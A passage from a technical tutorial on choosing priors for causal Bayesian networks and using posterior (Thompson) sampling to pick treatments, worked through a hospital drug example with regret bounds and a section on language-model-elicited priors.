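The two counts are m·A and (1−m)·A. Suppose a doctor puts the recovery rate of treated mild cases at 0.8, give or take 0.1. Then A = 0.16/0.01 − 1 = 15, and the prior is Beta(12, 3). If the doctor had said give or take 0.05, the prior would be Beta(50.4, 12.6), with A = 63, or about four times as many imaginary patients.

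The total count can also expose overconfidence. *Comment: The Need for Syncretism in Applied Statistics* (2010) points out that a strong prior may amount to claiming data that do not exist, which casts doubt on some experts' assertions. A doctor who has treated 20 such patients and knows of no studies has no basis for a count of 63.

The method of Heckerman and colleagues requires less from the expert, who gives one complete guess at the network's probabilities and one equivalent sample size for the whole network. Each row's total is then that size times the guessed probability of its parent values. With the hospital's true tables as the guess and a size of 50, the recovery rows get totals of 24 (untreated mild), 6 (treated mild), 4 (untreated severe) and 16 (treated severe). These totals suit a doctor who learned from watching this hospital, where untreated severe cases are rare. Someone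 who learned about the drug from a randomised trial would have seen as many untreated severe cases as treated ones, so the office should set the total for each recovery row separately.

The office can add old records directly to the prior counts. Records from another hospital are useful for the recovery rows if the drug works the same way there, but doctors there may prescribe differently and see a different mix of patients, so the treatment and severity rows may not apply. If the office only partly trusts the records, it can scale down their counts. At a quarter weight, 34 recoveries among 40 treated mild cases add 8.5 to the recovery count and 1.5 to the non-recovery count in that row.

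An expert can also supply a prior for the wrong quantity. Lattimore simulated a system in which Z influences both X and Y, and a hidden variable influences both Z and Y. An analyst can estimate the effect of X on Y by including Z in a regression, but the coefficient on Z then mixes the effect of Z on Y with the influence of the hidden variable. In the simulation, the effect of Z on Y was −1, but the coefficient was about +0.47. A prior centred on −1 biased the estimated effect of X, even with 1,000 data points. Lattimore warns that this mistake is easy to make when priors come from human judgement, because people think causally. For instance, someone measuring how marketing affects sales will naturally put a strongly negative prior on the coefficient for price, when the prior should describe how price and sales go together in the data.

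The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose that frailty, which nobody records, makes patients more likely to be severe cases and less likely to recover. The office can still estimate the drug's effect, because frailty influences treatment only through severity. A doctor asked how much severity itself harms a patient might reason that it lowers the untreated recovery rate from 0.7 to 0.5. But the row should hold the untreated recovery rate among severe patients as they arrive, which is 0.3 because many of them are frail. If the office enters the doctor's answer as Beta(10, 10) and keeps flat priors elsewhere, it will estimate a drug effect of 0.08 from the hundred passive records instead of 0.13.

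### Effects under flat rows

A flat prior on every row can amount to a strong belief about an effect. Consider a chain of binary variables, X₀ → X₁ → … → X_m, with flat rows. Let dᵢ be the amount by which setting Xᵢ₋₁ to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that Xᵢ is 1. It is the difference between two independent uniform numbers, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The probability that Xᵢ is 1 is a linear function of the probability that Xᵢ₋₁ is 1, with slope dᵢ. The slopes multiply along the chain, so the effect of X₀ on X_m is d₁ · d₂ ⋯ d_m. Because the links are independent with mean zero, the variances multiply too, and the effect has mean zero and variance (1/6)^m. The standard deviations, with those for the other two rules, are:

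| Links | Uniform | Jeffreys | BDeu, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.125 | 0.192 |

Suppose one modeller draws an arrow from drug to recovery, and another draws a chain from drug to blood pressure to clotting to recovery. Both use flat priors on every table row and would say they know nothing about the drug, but the second modeller's prior implies a typical effect six times smaller. Priors that favour probabilities near 0 or 1 only partly fix this. Even if every entry were 0 or 1 with equal chance, the standard deviation of the effect over three links would be 0.354. A modeller who expects the drug to work should give the rows of each table different means. With means of 0.8 and 0.2 in every link, the average effect over three links is 0.6³, or 0.216.

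Large tables also narrow the prior on the mean reward in another way. If the reward has n binary parents and the agent knows that their 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely, the passive mean reward is the average of 2ⁿ independent uniform numbers. Its standard deviation is √(1/(12 · 2ⁿ)), which is 0.204 for one parent and 0.036 for six. With six parents, the agent is about 95% sure, before seeing any patient, that the mean reward lies between 0.43 and 0.57. A single Beta prior on the mean reward would need a total count of 191 to be that narrow. If the true recovery rate were 0.9 in all 64 rows and the agent saw 128 passive patients, two in each row, it would estimate a mean reward of only about 0.7.

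When there are many kinds of patients, flat, independent rows also imply that confounding bias is probably small. The bias depends on how strongly treatment and recovery rates vary together across kinds of patients, and independent rows make any such pattern average out. With six binary features and all combinations equally likely, the prior standard deviation of the bias is only about 0.02. At the hospital, the doctors' selection of patients makes the recorded recovery rate with the drug 0.098 lower than the rate under do(X=1), which would be almost five standard deviations from zero under that prior. *The How and Why of Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference* (2021) calls this prior dogmatism, and *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) describes the independence assumption as an informative prior on selection bias. One remedy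 is to use each patient's probability of treatment as a predictor of the outcome, so that the model can more readily attribute differences between treated and untreated patients to confounding.

Flat priors on the rows can even carry information about which variable is the cause. The overall distribution of an effect is a weighted average of its rows, and averaging many rows drawn from flat priors gives something close to uniform. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that, under flat priors, the best guess is that the variable with the more uniform distribution is the effect. This guess is wrong about 40% of the time for variables with two values, but only 0.1% of the time for variables with ten. An agent that is unsure of its graph could therefore become confident about an arrow's direction purely because it chose flat priors.

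### The best action under flat rows

Elahi and colleagues drew 50,000 models from the prior to estimate what a flat prior on each table row implies about the best action on the hospital's graph. The passive action was best in about 8% of the models, and do(X=0) and do(X=1) were each best in about 46%, with a margin of error of just under one percentage point.

The passive action, do(), is rarely best because the doctors' treatment habits must already suit the patients. It beats do(X=0) only if the patients doctors treat gain from the drug on average, and it beats do(X=1) only if the patients they leave untreated do better without it on average. Both can hold only if the drug helps one severity group and harms the other, which has probability 1/2 under flat rows. The doctors must also treat the group that benefits at a sufficiently higher rate than the group that is harmed. An exact calculation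 gives a probability of 0.077 that do() beats both alternatives.

Knowing the doctors' habits would not change much. If the office knew that they treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, and kept flat rows elsewhere, the probability that do() is best would be 0.12. If they treated every severe case and no mild one, it would be 1/4, because do() would then be best only if the drug helped severe cases and harmed mild ones. An office with more faith in its doctors' judgement can build this into the counts, and even small changes have a large influence. For example, if doctors treat exactly the severe cases, the office could add one imaginary patient to each recovery row, with a recovery for treated severe and untreated mild cases and a failure for the other two rows. The probability that do() is best would then rise from 0.25 to 0.69.

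### Simulating from the prior

The office can find such commitments in advance, without any algebra, by simulating from its prior:

1. Draw a few thousand complete models, one row at a time.
2. In each model, compute the reward of every allowed action with the truncated factorisation.
3. Plot the rewards and the differences between them, and count how often each action is best.
4. Show the plots to people who know the subject, change the counts if the results look absurd to them, and repeat.

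With a flat prior on each row of the hospital model's probability tables, the rewards of do(X=0) and do(X=1) each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.24, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.33. Few doctors would expect a new drug to raise or lower the recovery rate by 33 percentage points.

*Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) avoids the problem by putting the prior directly on the effect, based on earlier studies, meta-analyses or expert opinion. It generally advises against non-informative priors and recommends testing how much the conclusions change under other reasonable priors. Posterior sampling on a causal model needs a prior for every row of the probability tables, but the office can still use a belief about the effect as a target for its simulations.

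Suppose past studies of similar drugs suggest that the effect is probably within 0.1 of zero, so the office wants its prior on the effect to have a standard deviation of 0.1. Given that 40% of cases are severe, independent rows with a mean of 0.5 give this standard deviation only if each recovery row has a total count of 25. But this prior would also imply that the office knows each recovery rate to within about 0.1, which it does not. Independent rows cannot represent the common belief that a drug has a modest effect on a recovery rate that is still unknown.

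### Linking similar rows

Hierarchical priors can express that belief. Azzimonti and colleagues assume that all rows of a table scatter around a shared average row μ, which is itself unknown and has its own Dirichlet prior. Given μ, each row has a Dirichlet prior with counts s·μ, where s sets how tightly the rows cluster. The estimate for value k in row j is

(N_jk + s · μ̂_k) / (N_j + s)

where N_jk is the number of cases in the row with that value, N_j is the row's total and μ̂ is the current estimate of the average row. Rows with many records largely determine μ̂, which then fills in for rows with few. A row with no records gets the table's average instead of 0.5.

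With a flat prior on μ and s = 16, the drug's effect has a standard deviation of about 0.1, as the office wanted, while each recovery rate still has a standard deviation of 0.30.

Azzimonti and colleagues tested the method on simulated tables with 20 to 640 records. It mostly matched or beat the usual estimates, with the largest gains for small samples and tables with many rows. The usual method did slightly better only in small samples where the true average row was uniform, as that method assumes. Dombowsky and Dunson also learn s from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

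Sharing one average across a whole table pulls the estimates for treated and untreated rows towards each other, which shrinks the drug's estimated effect towards zero. *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing* (2025) describes a finer arrangement, a tree that splits the table by one parent at a time, so that rows share more data if they differ only in the last few parents. The order of the parents therefore expresses a prior belief. If the drug comes last, treated and untreated patients of the same kind share data, which suits a drug that probably does little. If it comes first, data from treated patients mainly affects the estimates for other treated patients.

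Irons and Cinelli (2023), in *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments*, link the two arms of a trial through quantities that clinicians already use. If about 1% of people catch a disease, they argue, nobody expects the rate among vaccinated people to be far above 1%, but independent flat priors ignore this. They write the risk of a bad outcome with treatment as

r₁ = (1 − e) · r₀ + h · (1 − r₀)

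Here r₀ is the risk without treatment, e is the probability that treatment saves someone who would otherwise have the bad outcome, and h is the probability that it harms someone who would otherwise be fine. Each gets its own Beta prior. Suppose the office expects e to be about 0.25 and h about 0.05. If it learns that 70% of untreated severe cases fail to recover, it will expect 54% of treated ones to fail. If the untreated failure rate were 20%, it would expect 19%.

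Linked rows make posterior sampling slower. In the hierarchical model, the office must first draw μ from a posterior that has no simple formula. Given μ, the rows are independent again, and the office updates each one by counting. Azzimonti and colleagues reported in 2017 that a fast approximation took less than a second per table, while simulation took a couple of minutes.

### Priors from language models

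Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that medicine offers plenty of prior knowledge, but practitioners find it much easier to list causal links than to express what they know as probability distributions. Some researchers now ask language models for the numbers for these distributions.

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) used language models to set priors for 80 published networks, in fields from healthcare to finance. They gave a language model the graph and a description of each variable, and asked for the probability of every value in every row of the probability tables. They then multiplied these probabilities by a chosen weight to get prior counts, and added the counts from the data.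 The resulting estimates were closer to the published tables than estimates from uniform priors, most clearly with 3 to 30 records. With 3 records, they were also closer than estimates from 30 records and no prior. With 10,000 records, estimates from the data alone were closest.

The language model's prior also improved classification compared with using data alone. Across nine data sets, with graphs learned from the data, it raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 with 10 training records, but only from 0.71 to 0.72 with all the training data.

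Asking a model about each value separately usually worked better than asking for a whole row at once. Reading the probabilities off the model's next-word predictions did worse than random numbers. Among the models Nafar and colleagues tested, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o did best on medical networks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tended to be overconfident, doing best on networks with near-certain outcomes and worst on those with very uncertain ones. The published networks may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results. Nafar and colleagues advise vetting a model for its field as one would vet a human expert, and they say that beating a uniform prior does not qualify a model for safety-critical uses such as healthcare.

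A language model's probability does not come with a count. *ANCHOR* (2026) builds a causal network for each question and fills it in with single probabilities from a language model, so it doesn't supply counts either. An office that uses such answers as a prior must decide how many patients each one counts as. Suppose the true recovery rate of treated severe cases is 0.5, but a model puts it at 0.9 and the office gives that answer a count of 10. If five of the first ten such patients recover, the office's estimate will be 0.7.

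## Choosing an intervention by posterior sampling

The office combines its prior counts with the records so far to form beliefs about every row of the hospital's tables. It has to use these beliefs to choose an action for each new patient.

### The algorithm

For each patient, the office goes through five steps:

1. Draw a complete model by drawing one list of probabilities for every row from that row's Dirichlet distribution.
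2. Compute the expected reward of each allowed action in the drawn model, using the truncated factorisation.
3. Take the action with the highest expected reward.
4. Record the value of every variable.
5. Update the counts for every variable that the action did not set.

Elahi and colleagues give this procedure for any known graph of discrete variables without hidden common causes.

To draw a row with counts a₁, …, a_K, the office draws K independent numbers G₁, …, G_K, where G_k comes from a gamma distribution with a density proportional to g^(a_k−1) · e^(−g). It then divides each number by their sum S. To see why this works, write G_k = S·θ_k. The joint density of the G's, rewritten in terms of S and the shares θ_k, splits into two factors:

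S^(A−1) · e^(−S) and θ₁^(a₁−1) ⋯ θ_K^(a_K−1)

The shares are therefore independent of the sum and have a Dirichlet distribution. After the hundred passive records, the row for untreated severe cases is Beta(3, 7), so gamma draws of 3.6 and 3.9 would give a recovery rate of 3.6/7.5 = 0.48.

With a count as small as 1/4,096, as in the BDeu prior for ten binary features, a gamma draw is often too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. If this happens to every entry in a row, the office divides zero by zero. Drawing the logarithms of the gamma numbers avoids this.

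### A round after the hundred records

Suppose the office draws the following model from its beliefs after the hundred passive records:

| Row | Posterior mean | Drawn value |
|---|---|---|
| Z (severe) | 0.402 | 0.45 |
| X (drug), Z=0 | 0.210 | 0.20 |
| X (drug), Z=1 | 0.786 | 0.80 |
| Y (recovery), X=0, Z=0 | 0.700 | 0.74 |
| Y (recovery), X=1, Z=0 | 0.786 | 0.70 |
| Y (recovery), X=0, Z=1 | 0.300 | 0.48 |
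| Y (recovery), X=1, Z=1 | 0.500 | 0.42 |

No drawn value is more than 1.4 standard deviations from its mean, but together they reverse the order of the actions:

- do(X=0): 0.55 × 0.74 + 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.623
- do(X=1): 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.42 = 0.574
- do(): 0.55 × (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.70) + 0.45 × (0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.42) = 0.597

The office therefore withholds the drug, although do(X=0) has the lowest recovery probability under its average beliefs, 0.539 against 0.671 for do(X=1). Under the true tables, this choice leads to 0.14 fewer recoveries on average. But it also gives the office a record of an untreated patient, which goes into the row with only eight observations if the case is severe.

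Suppose the patient has a severe case and does not recover. The estimate for do(X=0) falls from 0.539 to 0.526, and the estimate for do(X=1) falls only from 0.671 to 0.669. If the patient had recovered, the estimate for do(X=0) would have risen to 0.563. For the next patient, the office draws a new model from the updated counts.

With its beliefs after the hundred records, the office would choose do(X=1) in roughly 82% of draws, do() in 12% and do(X=0) in 6%. These are also its current probabilities that each action is best, because the drawn model has the same distribution as the office's beliefs about the true model. Choosing each action with the probability that it is best is the rule Thompson proposed for two treatments. As records accumulate, the drawn models get closer to the true one and the office chooses inferior actions less often.

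The office has to compare all the actions in the same drawn model. If it drew a separate model for each action, it would compare do() and do(X=1) using different severity rates and different recovery rates for treated severe cases, although both actions depend on the same rows. The extra noise would make do() look better than do(X=1) in about 25% of rounds, compared with 17% when they share a model.

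### Why a single draw

An office that used its average beliefs would always choose do(X=1) at this point. It would do the same if it drew many models and averaged their rewards, because that average approaches the posterior mean. Averaging even a few draws removes most of the exploration. In a single drawn model, do(X=0) beats do(X=1) about one time in ten, but in an average of four models it does so about one time in 200.

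*Epsilon-Greedy Thompson Sampling to Bayesian Optimization* (Do, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2024) describes one draw and infinitely many draws as two extremes, the first favouring exploration and the second exploitation. The paper addresses a different problem, finding the lowest point of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate, and represents beliefs with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Its method uses a single draw with probability ε and an average of 50 draws otherwise. An office could do the same if it thought posterior sampling explored too much, but it would have to choose ε.

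*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how a single draw directs exploration. An agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action three times, with one success. If it always takes the action with the highest observed success rate, it will almost certainly never return to the third. Another common approach is to take that action most of the time and a random one otherwise, but this tries the second action as often as the third, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first. With flat priors, posterior sampling chooses the third action about 18% of the time and almost never chooses the second.

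Russo and colleagues also warn against a common misunderstanding. The agent should draw a success probability for each action, not a simulated success or failure. Suppose the office knew the true rewards exactly, 0.68 for do(X=1) and 0.54 for do(X=0), but simulated one patient for each action and chose the action whose patient recovered, breaking ties with a coin toss. It would choose do(X=0) in 43% of rounds, however many records it had.

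### Computing the rewards in larger graphs

In the hospital, each round takes 14 gamma draws and about a dozen multiplications. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of past patients, because the counts summarise all of their records.

In a larger graph, the office can save work by summing variables out one at a time. Suppose nine binary variables form a chain that ends in the reward. Calculating the passive reward directly would require adding up 512 products, one for each combination of values. The office can instead start with the first variable's two probabilities, combine them with the second variable's table to get the second variable's two probabilities, and continue down the chain, which takes fewer than 40 multiplications. In denser graphs, the intermediate results are tables that cover several variables, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the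 number of variables in the largest table.

When that takes too much computation, the office can simulate patients from the drawn model. For each patient, it fixes the variables that the action sets, then draws each of the others, parents first, from the table row that matches its parents' values. It then averages the rewards across patients. Shah and colleagues programmed both methods for their causal bandits. Simulation was easy to write but slow, so they used it mainly to show that the approach worked.

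Simulation also adds errors. In the model drawn above, the recovery probability under do(X=0) is 0.026 higher than under do(). With 1,000 simulated patients per action, the office would rank these two in the wrong order about 12% of the time. It can make this much less likely by simulating only the causes of recovery and averaging the drawn recovery probabilities, which avoids the randomness of individual recoveries. For do(X=0), this reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of 14.

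Drawing every row of a large table can also be too slow. With 20 binary causes, the recovery table has about a million rows. An office that simulates 1,000 patients per action needs at most 1,000 rows for each action, so it can draw each row when a simulated patient first needs it. It has to keep that row for the rest of the round so that it evaluates all the actions under the same model. It can also skip the tables of variables that do not influence the reward.

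### A decision procedure with three cases

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues, whose example is a choice between a pill and surgery, describe the problem as a repeated game between a doctor and a player called Nature. Nature gives the patient one of two diseases, the doctor chooses a treatment without knowing which, and Nature draws the consequences from the causal model. Since Nature does not care about the outcome, it is just a fixed random mechanism. They distinguish three cases:

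- If the doctor knows the whole model, they compute the probability that the patient lives under each treatment and choose the best.
- If the doctor knows only the graph, they keep Dirichlet beliefs about the rows, form a complete model from them, choose as if that model were true, and update the beliefs with the result.
- If the doctor does not know the graph either, they have to learn it as well. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues leave this case to future work.

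In the first two cases, the doctor needs the probability of the outcome under each treatment. Treatment T influences the patient's reaction R, and the disease D, the treatment and the reaction all influence whether the patient lives, Y. The published formula is

P(Y | do(T)) = P(Y | D, T, R) · P(R | T) · P(D)

The right-hand side depends on the disease and the reaction, but the left-hand side does not, so the formula is missing two sums. It should be

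P(Y | do(T)) = Σ_D Σ_R P(Y | D, T, R) · P(R | T) · P(D)

With binary variables, this adds up four products for each treatment. Without the sums, the doctor would get the probability of one particular combination of disease, reaction and outcome, and could rank the treatments wrongly.

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues write that the beliefs are used to specify a model, which leaves open whether the doctor draws the model at random. If the doctor does, the procedure is posterior sampling. If the doctor uses the average of each row, it is the greedy rule, which never explores on purpose. Their test also gave the simulated patient the most likely outcome of the chosen treatment instead of drawing the outcome at random. A doctor who counts such outcomes could come to believe that a treatment with a 60% survival rate nearly always works.

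Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018), in *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*, state the choice rule on its own: take the action a with the highest P(Y=1 | do(a)). With a binary outcome, this is the same as maximising expected reward. They only conjecture that an agent that applies the rule using its current beliefs will eventually get as much reward as a method known to find the best policy.

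### Beliefs about the reward's parents

In 2017, Vin Sachidananda and Emma Brunskill proposed a different way to organise the agent's beliefs. As Shah and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps a Dirichlet distribution for each action over the combinations of values that the reward's parents can take. It also keeps a belief about the reward rate of each combination, shared by all actions. An action's expected reward is the sum, over all combinations, of the combination's probability under that action times its reward rate.

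The method was designed for an unknown graph, so the agent treats all N recorded variables as possible parents of the reward. If the variables are binary, the distribution over their combined values needs 2^N counts for each action. Shah and colleagues assumed a known graph and kept only the reward's parents. The total counts below include two for each reward rate. The larger example has ten binary variables and a reward, each with at most two parents, and 20 actions that each set one variable to 0 or 1.

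| Beliefs | Hospital | Larger example |
|---|---|---|
| One Dirichlet for each table row | 14 | at most 78 |
| One Dirichlet for each action, over the reward's known parents | 20 | at most 88 |
| One Dirichlet for each action, over all variables | 20 | 22,528 |

When the graph is known, the two approaches need similar numbers of counts but use the data differently. After the hundred passive records, an office using the two-part method would know as much about the four recovery rates as one using a Dirichlet for each row. But it would have no evidence about how often severe cases occur under do(X=1), because it has never taken that action and the method cannot express that treatment leaves severity unchanged. If it started with a count of 1 for each of the two possible combinations, its estimate for do(X=1) would be 0.643 instead of 0.671. Uncertainty about the share of severe cases alone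 would give that estimate a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.07 from all sources of uncertainty together when each row has its own Dirichlet.

The two-part method has an advantage when the graph is wrong or incomplete. Because it learns directly how the reward's causes occur together under each action, a hidden variable that influences two of those causes does not bias its estimates. A hidden variable that influences both the reward and one of its causes would still bias the estimated reward rates.

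### The agent's own actions

Ortega and Braun derive posterior sampling from a different question: what would an agent who knew the true model do next? Let θ stand for a complete model and a*(θ) for the best action in it. They describe the history as if an informed agent had chosen every action:

P(θ, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …) = P(θ) · P(a₁ | θ) · P(o₁ | θ, a₁) · P(a₂ | θ) · P(o₂ | θ, a₂) ⋯

Here o₁ is what the agent observes after action a₁, and P(a | θ) is 1 for a*(θ) and 0 for every other action. The probability of each next action is then a mixture over models:

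P(next action = a | past) = Σ_θ P(a | θ) · P(θ | past)

To sample from this mixture, the agent draws θ from P(θ | past) and takes a*(θ), which is posterior sampling.

The hard part is computing P(θ | past). Suppose the office has just drawn the model above and given the patient no drug. An agent that knew the true model would withhold the drug only if do(X=0) were the best action. If the office conditioned on its own choice as if it were an observation, its probability that do(X=0) is best would rise from 6% to 100%, whatever happened to the patient, and it would never order the drug again.

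Ortega and Braun avoid this by treating past actions as interventions. The factors P(a | θ) for past actions become 1, which leaves

P(θ | past) ∝ P(θ) · P(o₁ | θ, a₁) · P(o₂ | θ, a₂) ⋯

The agent learns from the results of its actions, not from having chosen them. Ortega's *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule* illustrates this with a barometer. A rising barometer is evidence of good weather, but someone who pumps up the mercury learns nothing about the weather from the higher reading. For the same reason, the office should not count a treatment it ordered as evidence of the doctors' habits.

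The intervention is necessary only because the description assumes that an informed agent made the choices. The office knows that it chose do(X=0) by a random draw from its own beliefs, so ordinary Bayes' rule gives the same posterior. The derivation therefore doesn't change how the office learns, but it gives a reason to randomise, because the office is predicting an informed agent's choice and acting on a sample from that prediction.

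Ortega and Braun call the result the Bayesian control rule. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) presents it as the solution to a minimisation problem. Each possible environment has its own ideal controller, and the agent tries to behave as much like the right one as possible without knowing which it is. The distance from the right controller is measured by relative entropy, the expected extra surprise from using one probability distribution when another is true. The paper uses a causal version that treats the agent's actions as interventions, whereas ordinary relative entropy would treat them as observations. The mixture above minimises this causal version.

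Closeness to an informed agent is a different goal from high total reward. Ortega acknowledges that the rule does not maximise expected reward, but describes it as optimal in the sense of data compression, because it encodes the informed agent's actions and observations as efficiently as possible. Ortega and Braun argue on practical grounds that full planning takes too much computation. In the hospital, a passive round can produce eight different records and each of the other two actions four, so there are 16 possible pairs of action and record, and ten patients give 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences. Many sequences lead to the same counts, which reduces the work, but the work still grows quickly with the number of patients.

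The rule can also fail if an early mistake has permanent consequences, or if different environments look the same to the agent but require different actions. Neither applies to the hospital, where each patient is a new case and the office can try every action.

### When the office sees severity first

So far, the office has chosen an action before seeing the patient's notes. If it could read them first, it would only need to compare the actions' rewards for that patient. Elahi and colleagues use "context" for the variables that the agent sees before acting. Their agent chooses the action that has the highest expected reward under the drawn model, given the context.

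For a severe patient, the office would compare two drawn recovery rates. In the model above, these are 0.48 without the drug and 0.42 with it, so the office would withhold the drug. Across many draws from the same beliefs, it would order the drug for about 89% of severe patients and 77% of mild ones. It is less sure about mild cases because the estimated benefit is smaller, 0.086 compared with 0.2 for severe ones.

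If the office can see severity, it also doesn't need the passive action, do(). For a patient of known severity, do() gives a weighted average of the recovery rates with and without the drug, so it can't beat the better of the two. In the version of the hospital where the drug harms mild cases, the office could reach a recovery rate of 0.62 by treating only the severe ones, compared with 0.58 under do(). But if the doctors also saw something the office did not, such as frailty, do() could still be the best choice.

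Elahi and colleagues require that every cause of a context variable is also part of the context, so the office's action cannot change the context. A blood pressure reading taken after treatment could not be included, since the drug may have affected it. The context can also be evidence about the tables. If the office sees a severe case, it adds 1 to the count for severe cases before drawing a model, and must not add it again after treatment.

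### Which interventions to consider

The hospital has only three possible actions. With n binary variables that the agent can set, there are 3ⁿ, because the agent can set each one to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) shows how to shorten the list of actions using only the graph.

Some interventions are redundant. In a chain Z → X → Y, setting both Z and X has the same effect on Y as setting X alone. Lee and Bareinboim call a set of variables a minimal intervention set if no proper subset of it always gives the same reward. To test this, they remove the arrows into the set and check that every variable in it still has a directed path to the reward.

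Other interventions can never be the best. In the same chain, without hidden common causes, the reward from setting Z is an average of the rewards from setting X to 0 and to 1, so it cannot exceed the better of those two. A minimal intervention set is possibly optimal if, for some probability tables, setting it gives a higher reward than setting any other minimal set. If no hidden common cause connects the reward with any of its ancestors, the only possibly optimal set is the reward's parents. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, with four binary variables, keeping only the possibly optimal sets leaves 4 of the 81 interventions, while removing only the redundant ones leaves 49.

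By that rule, the hospital should set both severity and treatment, but it cannot set severity. Elahi and colleagues therefore remove severity from the graph and treat it as a hidden common cause of treatment and recovery. Hidden common causes can make it best not to intervene on a variable. In Lee and Bareinboim's example, a hidden coin U determines Z = 1 − U, X copies Z, and the reward is 1 when X and U differ. Without intervention, X always differs from U, so the reward is always 1. If the coin is fair and an agent sets X to a fixed value, the reward is 1 only half the time.

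Lee and Bareinboim's method for finding the possibly optimal sets considers only the reward and its ancestors. It starts with a group containing just the reward, adds every variable that shares a hidden common cause with a member, then adds every variable that the group influences, and repeats both steps until the group stops growing. The group's parents that lie outside it form a possibly optimal set. To find the others, the method removes the arrows into some of the variables, along with those variables' links to hidden common causes, and starts again from the reward.

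In the hospital's reduced graph, the group starts with recovery and then adds treatment, because the two share a hidden common cause. Treatment has no other parents, so the possibly optimal set is empty, which corresponds to do(). After the influences on treatment are cut, the group contains only recovery, and its only outside parent is treatment. This gives do(X=0) and do(X=1), so all three of the hospital's actions stay on the list.

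An agent that learns about each intervention separately benefits greatly from a shorter list, since it would otherwise have to try useless interventions to rule them out. An agent that draws complete models benefits less. Every model it draws follows the graph, so an intervention that can never be the best will not be the best in any of them, and leaving it off the list only saves computation. Redundant interventions, however, tie with simpler ones. The agent should break these ties in favour of setting fewer variables, since each variable it leaves alone adds an observation to that variable's table.

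## How fast the method learns

While the office is learning, posterior sampling gives some patients an inferior treatment. A regret bound is an upper limit on the expected loss from this over T rounds. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) derives one by comparing each round's expected loss with the information it provides about which action is best. On average, a round can have a large loss only if it also provides a lot of this information. Since there is only so much to learn about which action is best, only a limited number of rounds can have large losses.

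### Uncertainty about the best action

The argument measures uncertainty by entropy. If p_a is the office's probability that action a is best, the entropy is

H = −Σ_a p_a · log p_a

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the office is sure which action is best, and highest when all actions are equally likely to be best, which for three actions gives log 3 = 1.099. After the hundred passive records, the office's probabilities were 0.82 for do(X=1), 0.12 for do() and 0.06 for do(X=0), and the entropy was 0.586. The information in a round is the amount by which the office expects the entropy to fall.

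The tables do not appear in this formula. An office could be very unsure how often untreated severe patients recover, but the entropy would still be zero if the drug were best at every plausible value of that rate.

### Regret and information in one round

Suppose the office can only give or withhold the drug and sees only whether the patient recovers. It knows that 54% of patients recover without the drug. With the drug, the rate is either 68% or 40%, and the office considers the two equally likely.

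Posterior sampling gives the drug to half the patients. If the drug works, leaving a patient untreated lowers the expected number of recoveries by 0.14, and if the drug does harm, treating a patient lowers it by the same amount. Either way the expected regret is 0.07 per round. The office learns nothing from untreated patients, because it already knows their recovery rate. After a treated patient recovers, the probability that the drug works rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and after a failure it falls to 0.35. The expected fall in entropy is 0.040 per treated patient, or 0.020 per round.

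Russo and Van Roy call the squared regret divided by the information the information ratio. Here it is 0.07² / 0.020 = 0.245. For posterior sampling with K actions and a binary reward, it never exceeds K/2, which is 1 in this example. Elahi and colleagues prove this for causal models in four steps:

1. Let μ_a be the office's current estimate of the reward of action a, and let μ*_a be what the estimate would be if the office learned that a is the best action. Posterior sampling takes each action with the probability p_a that it is best, so the expected regret is Σ_a p_a(μ*_a − μ_a). In the example, this is ½ × (0.68 − 0.54) + ½ × (0.54 − 0.54) = 0.07.
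2. The square of a sum of K terms is at most K times the sum of their squares. The squared regret is therefore at most K · Σ_a p_a²(μ*_a − μ_a)². In the example, 0.0049 is less than 0.0098.
3. Pinsker's inequality states that the squared gap between two probabilities is at most half the relative entropy between them. If D_a is the relative entropy for action a, the squared regret is at most (K/2) · Σ_a p_a² D_a, or 0.0102 in the example.
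4. The information in a round is a sum over pairs of actions, a and b. Each pair contributes p_a · p_b times the relative entropy between the reward distribution of a if b is best and its current distribution. No term is negative, and the terms with b = a add up to the sum in step 3. The squared regret is therefore at most K/2 times the information, or 0.0200 in the example.

The fourth step relies on the office choosing its action by a random draw from its beliefs. Given the past records, this choice is independent of which action is best, so only the result provides information about the best action.

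### Adding up the rounds

By the fourth step, the regret in each round is at most √(K/2 · I), where I is the information in that round. The entropy starts at H and cannot fall below zero, so the information over all rounds adds up to at most H. For a given total, a sum of square roots is largest when the information arrives in equal portions of H/T. The total regret is then at most

T · √(K/2 · H/T) = √(K · H · T / 2)

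The worst case for this argument is therefore an office that learns a little in every round but never settles the question. Even then, regret per round shrinks like 1/√T.

If the office sees a context such as severity before acting, it has to learn the best action for each context. The entropy then covers the whole list of best actions, and it is at most the number of contexts times log K. That gives the bound of Elahi and colleagues for a known graph with unknown tables:

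√(T × actions × contexts × log(actions) / 2)

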